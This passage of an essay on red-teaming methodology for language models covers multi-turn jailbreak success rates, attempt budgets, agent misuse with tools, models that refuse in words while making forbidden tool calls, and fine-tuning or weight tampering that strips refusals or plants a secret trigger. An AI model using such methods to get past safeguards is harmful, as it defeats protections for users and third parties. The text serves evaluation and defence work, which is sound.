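Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but they are too coarse to compare two similar models. The forecasts also rest on only ten points, so they change with the sample. Most experiments tracked the probability of one exact sentence, although a smaller test that accepted any answer containing a key term also gave accurate forecasts.

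All these methods assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are specific to one set of goals and one pipeline. An attacker who learns from refusals may succeed more often than forecast, and one whose account the provider closes after 20 attempts will succeed less often. A report should distinguish the numbers of attempts the tester ran from those she extrapolated to.

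### What tests of longer conversations have found

The best-known early evidence comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences built on Llama 3 8B. For each of 240 goals, up to three people worked independently for at most 30 minutes each. They succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of goals, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues also attacked three of the defences with six automated single-turn methods. At least one method worked on 8.3% of goals for one defence, 10.0% for another and 68.3% for the third.

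More than 91% of the successful human attacks on these goals took more than one turn. The extra turns may not have caused the success, because the red-teamers could also adapt to the model's responses, start again and choose among three temperatures, with no limit on the number of messages. Li and colleagues caution against a one-to-one comparison with the automated attacks. Still, their result shows that a low ASR under a set of automated single-turn attacks is weak evidence of safety against a skilled person with half an hour.

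*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of a multi-turn conversation by presenting the same content in one message and across several. Models that resisted one form did not always resist the other.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) is a newer comparison by two researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products. It reports single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models. Gemini 3 Pro's ASR rose from 18% in the single-turn test to 73% in the multi-turn one, while Amazon's Nova Lite's fell from about 64% to 29%. Eight of the 15 models had a difference of more than 15 points between the two tests.

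Their most useful result for compound testing concerns Grok 4.1 Fast, which they ran with its reasoning mode off and on.

| Grok 4.1 Fast | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn ASR | 34.15% | 23.98% | −10.17 points |
| Multi-turn ASR | 88.30% | 43.47% | −44.83 points |

Reasoning was associated with a much larger fall in jailbreak success in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. The difference also appears in the odds of success, which fell by about 39% in the single-turn test and 90% in the multi-turn test. A tester who used only single messages would have missed most of the benefit of reasoning.

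The 45-point fall is far too large to be noise, even though the roughly 470 multi-turn attacks on each model came from only about 97 conversations. The number of turns may not explain the contrast between the two rows, because the two tests used different attacks and different units of counting (prompts in one, attacks within conversations in the other). Conley and Chang call their design comparative, not causal. The result also covers only one model, which xAI has since replaced.

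An average can also misrepresent the effect of longer conversations. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that authorise payments, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks in seven categories. In one category, successes rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Across the other six, they rose from 9 in about 36,000 to 18 in about 34,000. Pooling all seven makes multi-turn attacks look about 14 times as successful, but without that one category the ratio is about two and is based on very few successes. *APort Vault* recommends reporting the effect by technique.

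### Whether extra turns are only extra tries

One argument against treating multi-turn attacks as especially dangerous is that they get more responses from the model, and so have more chances to succeed. Suppose a single-turn attack succeeds 5% of the time on every goal, and a ten-turn attack has an ASR of 35%, seven times as high. Ten separate tries with the single-turn attack would succeed on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of goals, and the attacker would not need to plan a conversation.

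Scoring rules can hide how many tries a test gives the attacker. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that a test that counts success at any of N turns is comparable to a single-turn test with N tries, while one that scores only the last turn is comparable to a single try. Final-turn scoring is fair for comparing attack methods, but it understates a real attacker's success, since she would keep a harmful answer from turn four even if the model refused at turn ten.

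Attack budgets explain some published results. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 goals and four models. Under a generous budget, each attack followed its original design with up to 50 interactions. Under a tight budget, each was limited to ten interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The success rates of three attacks fell by 12 to 36 points under the tight budget. The other two changed little, from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 5. On GPT-5, the attack that led under the generous budget fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, behind another that scored 65.4%.

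Two other results support the sceptical view more directly. In an agent setting, *David vs. Goliath* (2026) found that attackers limited to one message but given more tokens peaked at a 73.1% success rate, compared with 77.4% for attackers allowed up to three turns. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues condensed multi-turn human jailbreaks into single prompts and found that they remained effective.

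The strongest version of the argument is that conversation helps an attacker find a working request, but the model would often have answered that request in a single message. This is plausible for many attacks, but the evidence does not establish it for all of them. *MT-JailBench* had no single-turn arm, so it is unclear whether its two stable attacks beat ten separate tries. The condensed prompts came from conversations in which people had already succeeded, so any estimate of the effort behind those prompts should include the conversations.

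An extra turn can also help an attacker less than a fresh attempt, because a refusal stays in the conversation. Some of Li and colleagues' red-teamers reported that, with two of the defences, one refusal or garbled answer made the rest of the conversation useless, so they had to start again or go back to an earlier point. A test without restarts would make such a defence look stronger than it is against a user who can start a new conversation.

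A fair comparison needs the same goals, model and judge in both arms, and it has to match four other things.

- **Responses.** Every answer the attacker sees counts, including retries and those from abandoned conversations.
- **Tokens.** At each turn the model rereads the conversation so far. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, ten turns make it reread 22,500 tokens that ten separate tries would not include. The tester can rarely match responses and tokens at once, so she should match whichever limits the attacker and report the other.
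- **Feedback.** If the multi-turn attacker reads each answer before writing her next message, the single-turn attacker should be able to revise her prompt after each refusal.
- **Resets and retries.** Both attackers need the same freedom to discard a failed answer, go back to an earlier point or start again.

Feedback and shared context are separate factors, so a tester can cross them in a four-cell design, with ten responses per goal in each cell.

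| | Messages written in advance | Messages revised after each answer |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation each time | Ten fixed tries | Ten tries that adapt |
| One continuing conversation | Ten scripted turns | Ten turns that adapt |

The difference between the rows measures the effect of continuing the conversation, and the difference between the columns measures the effect of feedback. Most published comparisons are between the top-left and bottom-right cells, often with only one response in the top-left cell, so they cannot separate these effects from each other or from the effect of the number of responses.

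### What a multi-turn protocol must report

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends fixing the attempt budgets before the test begins. Otherwise a tester can stop at whichever number of attempts gives the result she wants. For a multi-turn test, readers also need enough detail to work out how many chances the attacker had.

- The maximum number of turns, and how many turns the successful attacks took.
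- The limits on retries, restarts and different strategies, and the total number of responses drawn per goal.
- Who or what wrote the attacker's messages, whether they were scripted or adaptive, and what the attacker could see.
- Whether refusals stayed in the conversation or the attacker could remove them.
- Whether the judge scored the last answer, every answer or the conversation as a whole, and what made an attack stop.
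- The model's temperature and reasoning setting, and the tokens or time spent.
- The ASR at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 responses, with a breakdown by class of attack.

A tester might report the headline result as: "In one adaptive conversation of up to ten responses, without restarts, the attack succeeded on 34% of 200 goals, counting success at any turn. In ten separate adaptive tries, it succeeded on 29%." The five-point gap amounts to ten goals, so the tester should also publish the result for each goal under both conditions. Readers can then see whether the conversation succeeded on any goals where the separate tries failed.

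## Giving the model tools

A chatbot's harmful answer is only text that someone still has to act on, whereas a model with tools can take the action itself. It can browse the web, run code or call other companies' services, and the software around it feeds each result back so it can choose its next step. Such a system is called an agent.

An agent can do harm by making a payment or deleting a file, which a judge that reads only the final message may miss. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that refuses to describe malware but will run a command that downloads it. A task can also take many steps, and the model may refuse, fail or give up at any of them. In the tasks of *AgentHazard* (2026), each step looks plausible by itself and only the whole sequence is harmful, so the tester has to score the complete run. Whatever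 the tools return, such as web pages and emails, also becomes part of the model's input.

### Misuse by the user and instructions planted by others

That last change makes a second kind of attacker possible. In direct misuse, the user asks the agent for something harmful. In indirect prompt injection, the user's request is harmless, but a third party has hidden instructions in something the agent reads.

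Direct misuse and indirect prompt injection need separate tests because the right behaviour differs. An agent should refuse a harmful user, but it should carry on with a harmless user's task and ignore any planted text. Gray Swan publishes separate benchmarks for the two. If a user plants the text herself, for example by sending the agent to a page she wrote, that is still direct misuse, even though part of the attack arrives through a tool. The evidence below is all about direct misuse.

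### Crossing tools with an attack

To separate the effect of tools from the effect of an attack, a tester needs both factors in one design.

1. Write each goal as a chat request and as a tool task. The chat version might ask for the text of a fraudulent invoice, and the tool version might ask the agent to email one to a customer.
2. Run both versions with and without the same attack, keeping the system prompt, sampling settings and attempt budget fixed.
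3. Write a harmless version of each task that needs the same tools and about as many steps, and run it in the same cells.
4. Score the model's words and its actions separately.

The interaction in percentage points is then:

interaction = ASR(tools and attack) − ASR(tools only) − ASR(attack only) + ASR(neither)

*AgentHarm*, an early benchmark of agent misuse by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), includes nearly all of this design. They wrote 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, with simulated tools and a harmless counterpart for each task. In a side experiment, they rewrote some tasks as similar chat requests and ran both versions with and without a fixed attack template first developed for chatbots. They report refusal rates, and subtracting these from 100% gives the share of requests that each model did not refuse.

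| Model | Chat | Chat and attack | Tools | Tools and attack | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 68.2% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 0 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.4% | 27.3% | 18.2% | 9.1% | −25 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.8% | 0% | 13.6% | 31.8% | +25 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 27.3% | 11.4% | 70.5% | +36 points |

Without an attack, tools made refusals less common on all four models, but with the attack, results varied by model. The separate effects of the tools and the attack exactly predict the combined result for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they predict 34%, about half the observed rate, and the log-odds prediction is still only 50%. On Claude 3 Haiku, the attack made the agent refuse more often.

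The samples are small. The paper mentions 76 tasks, but every published rate is a multiple of 1/44, so each cell probably had 44 tasks. That gives each interaction a standard error of roughly 10 to 13 percentage points if the cells are independent. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is unlikely to be noise, but the results for the two older Claude models are less certain. The chat requests were similar but not identical to the tool tasks, so some of the apparent effect of tools may come from the change of request.

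Leaving one combination of conditions untested makes it impossible to calculate the interaction. The best-known figures from the same period come from Kumar and colleagues' 2024 study of browser agents. As *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises them, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat, 74% when the browser agent received a direct request, and 100% when it faced several attacks. Adding a browser had a very large effect, but without a success rate for chat under the same attacks, we can't tell whether the browser made those attacks more effective.

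### Inability that looks like refusal

An agent that can't complete a harmful task does no harm, so a poorly designed test will count it as safe. AgentHarm helps distinguish inability from refusal by scoring harm and refusal separately. The harm score comes mainly from handwritten checks, such as whether the agent called the right functions in the right order, and includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. A separate judge decides whether the agent refused.

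Under the attack, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus refused almost the same share of tasks (42.3% and 41.7%), but Gemini's harm score was about half of Claude's (23.3% and 45.7%). Much of that difference was probably due to Gemini being less capable, not safer, because on the harmless tasks that they didn't refuse, Gemini scored 39.7% and Claude 66.8%. A more capable successor to Gemini with the same refusal rate would do more harm.

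The harmless tasks also show whether an attack damages the model's abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it accepted under attack and 82.0% on the harmless ones, so on these fairly simple tasks the attack removed refusals with almost no loss of competence.

A good harmless task stays as close as possible to the harmful one. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open-weight models a web address and a tool for fetching the page. The harmful requests asked the model to use the page for one of 296 harmful purposes, and the harmless requests asked for a summary of the same page. The models called the tool for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests but for only 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. Every model could use the tool, so a low rate on harmful requests wasn't due to inability.

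### Matched comparisons from 2026

In the cleanest comparison on commercial models, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) sent 11 models the same harmful requests about images with and without tools for zooming, labelling, reading text and running code. Tools raised the share of requests that each model failed to refuse by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The share rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

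Takehi and colleagues also checked whether the instructions for using tools caused the rise. They tested the five commercial models with and without tools under two styles of prompt. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points under a minimal prompt and 4.2 under a structured one, while the style of prompt changed it by at most 0.5. In another test, replacing the zoom tool with one that returned the original image barely changed the failure rate (34.0% against 34.2%). The act of using a tool therefore seems to matter more than what the tool returns.

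They suggest that tool results bury the harmful request under other text. Their best evidence is that repeating the original request just before the final answer made refusals more common on every model they tested. Failures also became more common as the number of tool calls rose, but this is weak evidence, since a model that refuses at once has no reason to call a tool.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects on eight open-weight models. It presented AgentHarm's tasks in stages, from ordinary chat to an explicit instruction to use tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the tasks in chat and 96% when a system prompt described it as an agent but gave it no tools. It refused 40% when it was shown the tools but told to reply in prose, and 10% when it was told to use them. Across the eight models, refusal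 rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between ordinary chat and the instruction to use tools. The agent-style system prompt alone had little consistent effect, so most of the fall came from the tools and the instruction to use them.

Chat results also poorly predicted how the models ranked when told to act. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each refused about 97% of the tasks in chat, but when told to act, Qwen3-8B refused 54% and Qwen3-32B refused 30%. With the same search budget, an automated attack overcame refusals more easily in the tool version than in chat.

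This comparison is weakened by a difference in scoring. A language model judged the chat answers, while a program checked the tool runs for calls to the task's target functions. If a model made the call incorrectly or gave harmful advice in prose, the program would have counted a refusal, making the fall in refusals look smaller. Errors by the chat judge could bias the result either way. Takehi and colleagues used one judge for both conditions and always scored a written answer, which may partly explain why their differences are smaller. Their models were also stronger, but the newest commercial ones date from spring 2026, and Gray Swan's tracker already lists newer generations from OpenAI and Google.

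### When tools seem to make a model safer

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law for *Behavior Beyond Text*. The prompts come in matched sets of three: a chat request, a version that offers tools, and a version that offers tools and adds pressure resembling a jailbreak. Their main measure is how many of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it was given tools. The last two columns below come from the version with tools but no added pressure.

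| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |

The last column supports the paper's conclusion that models often make unsafe tool calls for requests they refused in chat. For Qwen3-14B, a chat refusal barely predicted whether it would make an unsafe call. Requests it had refused in chat led to unsafe calls 52% of the time, compared with about 62% for those it had not refused.

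But the last column counts changes in only one direction, leaving out requests that the model answered in chat but handled safely with tools. In the first two columns, three of the five models made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. Gupta and colleagues argue that text-only tests make agents look safer than they are, but these totals clearly support that only for Qwen3-14B and, by a small margin, Llama-3.1-70B.

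The totals also don't prove that the other three models were safer with tools. Command R 7B called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools for 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so its low rate on harmful requests partly reflects that it uses tools less often in general. A model may also give harmful advice in its reply without calling a tool, which a count of unsafe calls would miss.

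The design can't measure the interaction either, because Gupta and colleagues added the pressure only to the tool version. The pressure raised Qwen3-14B's rate in the last column from 52% to 66%, but without a chat version under the same pressure, the results can't show whether tools made the model more sensitive to it.

### A factorial test of agents

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) has the largest crossed design among these tests. It crosses six models, six professional fields, nine scenarios, three system prompts, two wordings and three levels of outside enforcement in a full factorial, with three runs per combination and a planned total of 17,496 runs. Seven of the scenarios contain requests for forbidden data, some through an attack and some plainly, and the other two contain legitimate requests.

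According to the paper's subtitle, text safety does not transfer to tool calls. But every run gave the model tools, and without a chat condition the experiment can't measure how much safety is lost when tools are added. The main results also pool the seven scenarios, so they don't separate the effect of an attack from that of a plain request. An analyst could separate the two using the scored data, which are public.

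The system prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs when the prompt encouraged tool use, 31% under a neutral prompt and 73% when the prompt stressed safety. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided them in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%.

Claude made no tool calls in 74% of these runs, and Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of its lead to this. Among runs with at least one call, the six models' safe rates were all between 11% and 24%. But that restriction excludes every run in which a model made no call, which is usually the right response to a request for forbidden data, so I would not conclude that the models are about equally unsafe. To tell whether Claude was refusing these requests or is generally reluctant to use tools, we need to know how often it used them on the legitimate requests. Cartagena and Teixeira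 used those requests to check for false alarms, which occurred in 3.8% of runs, not to test ability.

DeepSeek V3.2 is a clearer case of reluctance to call tools. Encouraging it to use tools raised its safe rate from 21% to 50%, largely because the share of runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%. Nobody has explained that rise, but it seems unlikely that the prompt made the model more careful.

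The enforcement results are a reason to record attempts as well as completed actions. Under the neutral prompt, blocking forbidden calls reduced the share of runs in which private data reached the model's reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, but it had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls. A test that counted only completed actions would wrongly attribute the effect of blocking to the model.

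### Refusing in words while acting, and the reverse

Scoring words and actions separately reveals runs on which the two scores disagree.

| What the model does | Score from its words | Score from its calls |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and makes no harmful call | Safe | Safe |
| Refuses but makes a harmful call | Safe | Unsafe |
| Makes no call but writes a harmful answer | Unsafe | Safe |
| Makes a harmful call and does not refuse | Unsafe | Unsafe |

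The outcome in the second row, a written refusal alongside a forbidden tool call, can be common. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of those, or 79%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. Nawal and colleagues found that 33.6% of the tool calls their models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

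These two figures measure different behaviour. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's reply after all its calls had finished, so in some of their cases the model may have looked up private data and then declined to reveal it. Such a lookup is still a violation if it is forbidden, but it is less serious than revealing the data. In Nawal and colleagues' test, the tool only fetched a page, so only the answer that followed could do harm. Averaged across the seven models, 74.5% of those answers were harmful.

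Nawal and colleagues also give the best example of the third row. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, and a test that scored only the runs with a call would have put its overall rate of harm at 7.8%. But the model often answered from memory instead, and counting those answers raises the rate to 67.2%. For two of the Llama models, answers without a call added nothing to the rate, so the error from ignoring them varies greatly between models.

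In longer tasks, the tester also has to record when the agent refuses. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that an agent may accept a harmful task at the first step and refuse partway through. Refusal rates were markedly higher over whole runs than at the first step, so a test that stops after one step can underestimate how often an agent refuses. Four open-weight agents never refused.

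An agent may refuse only after it has already done harm. For example, it may send one fraudulent payment and then decline to send a second, and a judge that checks only whether a refusal appears anywhere in the run would count it as safe. AgentHarm's refusal judge reads every message for this reason, and the harm score still counts the steps the agent completed before it stopped. A tester can go further by logging the first harmful action and the first refusal in each run, and counting a run as fully refused only if it contains a refusal and no harmful action.

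## Testing fine-tuned and modified models

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples so that it does one job better or adopts a particular style. It changes the model's weights, whereas system prompts, conversations and tools change the model's input. The developer's refusal training also depends on those weights, so fine-tuning can weaken it.

### Who can change a model

A customer can fine-tune a closed model through the provider's service by supplying examples for her use case, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains. She never receives the weights, so the provider can check what she is doing. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks on tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One screens the training data. The other simulates conversations with the finished model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Both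 look for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, so passing them is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help with, say, a cyberattack.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a more thorough check in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, using an AI agent that can inspect the training data and question the model before and after tuning. In more than 1,400 audits, the best version caught 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If ten of every 10,000 jobs were malicious, it would catch about six and also flag about 100 harmless jobs. The 1% figure is uncertain because the study included only five harmless models. Subtle, accidental damage from harmless tuning remained hard to detect, so a customer can't leave the testing to the provider.

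OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them without anyone checking, or use a version that someone else has modified. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

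### Accidental and deliberate loss of safeguards

A company that fine-tunes a model on its old support tickets may weaken the model's refusals by accident. To check, it should tune the model as it normally would and then attack the result with prompts. A developer about to publish weights needs to know what the model could do for someone who deliberately removes the refusals, so it should search for the most damaging modification. Prompt attacks matter less in that test, because a model that no longer refuses will answer harmful requests without a jailbreak.

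A model's robustness can differ greatly between harmless and malicious modifications. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on open-weight models. It graded each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing it was, so its averages are not ASRs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless tuning and 0.85 after malicious modifications. A version with an added defence averaged 0.26 and 0.85. The defence would help a company that plans to tune the model on its own data, but it does nothing against someone trying to remove the safeguards.

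Samples of real tuned models often mix ordinary fine-tunes with models modified to remove refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) deliberately included both kinds when it selected public versions of two small models from Hugging Face, nine in one family and five in the other. This mix is reasonable for auditing models in circulation, but the average result depends on how many intentionally unsafe models the tester includes, so she should report the two groups separately.

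### Crossing model versions with attacks

The tester looks for accidental damage by making model version a factor with three settings: the original, one tuned on harmless data, and one tuned on the same data plus safety data (harmful requests paired with refusals).

1. Check that the tuning improved the intended task, since nobody would deploy a version that it didn't improve.
2. Send the same goals to every version, in plain form and under an attack.
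3. Run both forms with and without a safety system prompt, which gives 12 cells.
4. Keep the judge, sampling settings and attempt budget fixed, and send harmless requests too, to catch excessive refusals.
5. If the question is about the training data and not one finished model, repeat the tuning several times, because two runs on the same data can give different models.

These invented results are for 200 goals.

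| Version | Plain | Plain, safety prompt | Attack | Attack, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 1% | 10% | 6% |
| Harmlessly tuned | 3% | 1% | 48% | 22% |
| Tuned with safety data | 2% | 1% | 35% | 12% |

On plain requests, tuning added two successes in 200, which could easily be chance, but under attack it raised the ASR by 38 points. The interaction is therefore 37 points. Measuring in percentage points doesn't explain this gap, because adding the separate effects of tuning and the attack in log-odds predicts an ASR of only about 14% for the tuned model under attack. A company that tested only plain requests would also conclude that the safety data had repaired the damage, when it had removed only about a third of it.

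As with system prompts, replaying an attack can understate the damage done by tuning, so the tester should rebuild some attacks on the tuned model. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for this kind of audit, is meant for the downstream developer who did the tuning, on the grounds that she is best placed to measure and repair the change. She also knows which task the tuned model has to do well.

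### Evidence from harmless tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early results in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They sent 330 plain harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after fine-tuning. One pass over a harmless instruction dataset raised the share of answers with the highest harm score from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2. Deliberately harmful tuning raised the shares to 91.8% and 80.0%, respectively. Mixing safety examples into the harmless data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 31.8% to about 20–22%, and using 1,000 examples helped little more than using 250.

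Plain requests sometimes reveal the damage from fine-tuning, but they can also leave it mostly hidden. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the trigger. Testing each version of a model against standard attacks would not reliably expose this behavior either, unless an attack happened to contain the trigger.

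Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, raised a fair objection to the harmless-tuning result. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-2, the tuned model was no better at following instructions, so a company would have no reason to deploy it. They instead chose tuning tasks with a measurable benefit. Tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics raised its accuracy from about 20% to 33%. They then ran a real version of the 12-cell grid.

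| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Direct requests | Direct, safety prompt | Disguised requests | Disguised, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Tuned on mathematics | 0.26% | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| Tuned with safety data | 0% | 0% | 14% | 4% |

The tuned model looks unchanged on the direct requests, which are the 520 in AdvBench. On a second list of 400 direct requests, which Lyu and colleagues drew from categories where tuned models tend to do worse, the ASR without a safety prompt rose from 2.75% to 11%. Safety data lowered it to 0.25%, but helped much less with the disguised requests, probably because the safety examples were short, direct requests.

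The disguised column is based on 100 prompts that begin like mathematics problems and end in variations on one harmful request, so it is closer to a test of one goal in 100 wordings than of 100 goals. The disguise also matches the tuning data. The rise from 4% to 22% is too large to be sampling noise over those wordings. The fall from 22% to 14% could be noise, since the standard error of the difference is about five points if the two results are independent.

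The system prompt used during tuning also mattered. For the results in the table, Lyu and colleagues tuned without a safety prompt. When they used the same safety prompt in both tuning and testing, the ASR on disguised requests was 38%, compared with 5% when they used it only in testing. A tester who receives a tuned model should therefore ask which system prompt its training examples contained.

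Fine-tuning also weakens refusals in newer models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a Llama 3 model, both with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the ASR to 59.6% for one and 85.7% for the other. A model's score before fine-tuning may therefore not predict how well it refuses afterward.

Safety can differ between versions of a model, even when they come from the same developer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested 340 combinations of 17 model configurations and 20 prompt styles, and also audited twelve variants of OLMo 3, an open model family. The other variants gave unsafe answers more often than Instruct did, so a score for "OLMo 3" is incomplete without the name of the variant.

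### Tuned models that no longer make sense

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities as well as its refusals, which makes safety scores harder to interpret. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Its conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning changed with the benchmark and the judge. The paper recommends that testers fine-tune for a specific capability and measure it alongside safety, which would also rule out models that nobody would use.

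Missing answers cause a similar problem. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave unsafe answers 18.3% of the time on one benchmark, compared with about 55% for two other small reasoning models. But the paper's audit recorded an answer from VibeThinker for only 63.8% of the prompts. If the 18.3% counts missing answers as safe, about 29% of the recorded answers were unsafe.

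An attacker's search can also produce a useless model. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the modification that most increased the harmfulness score, one resulting version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It would comply with harmful requests but might be too damaged to help with them. They therefore counted a modification only if the MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than a tenth of its original value.

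### Searching for the worst modification

With that limit in place, Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models. They tried 40 configurations of each kind on every model and kept the most harmful. All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Most had no more than 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests on a 32-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model gave scores between 0.86 and 0.93.

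A high final score does not always mean that tampering had a large effect. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest scores, but it started at 0.64, so tampering added only 0.26. The highest of 40 noisy results also tends to be somewhat too high, which a tester can correct for by rerunning the winning configuration on new goals.

A claim that a defence resists tampering should state how much effort the attacker made, much as an ASR should state the number of attempts allowed. One defence cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but every defence in that comparison left the score at 0.82 or above against the full-strength version. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that defences were reported to withstand thousands of training steps, while outside red-teamers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred. Another defence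 lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended one.

### Tampering as an upper estimate

Prompt attacks give only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating an upper bound by altering the model's weights or internal activations, even for models that outsiders can only prompt. Tampering gives an attacker more control than prompting does, so the best tampering attack should usually be more successful than the best prompt attack.

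They tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning, here training meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each version and scored them by the model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompt attacks, which most of the team had not seen, and the fine-tuning attacks matched or beat those on 60 versions.

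Prompt attacks can miss knowledge that tampering attacks recover. The version that scored best for unlearning answered 26% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the model's 70% before unlearning. A tester who used only prompt attacks might have concluded that the training had removed the knowledge, when it had mostly hidden it.

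Tampering gives an estimate rather than a true upper bound, since on the model before unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%. The 65 model versions are also far from independent, because 64 of them are eight snapshots from each of eight unlearning methods, all starting from the same model.

There is less evidence on jailbreaks. Che and colleagues tested nine models trained to refuse or comply. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to succeed more often than prompt attacks, but they found no reliable correlation between the two. A tester therefore can't assume that the model most resistant to tampering will also be the most resistant to prompt attacks. Tampering tests may also give too loose an upper estimate of prompt-attack success to be useful. Every model in TamperBench could reach a score above 0.74, so for a refusal-trained model, the tests would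 probably show only that the highest possible success rate for prompt attacks is somewhere between the best rate found so far and nearly 100%. Tampering tests are more useful for checking whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or only refuses to share it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

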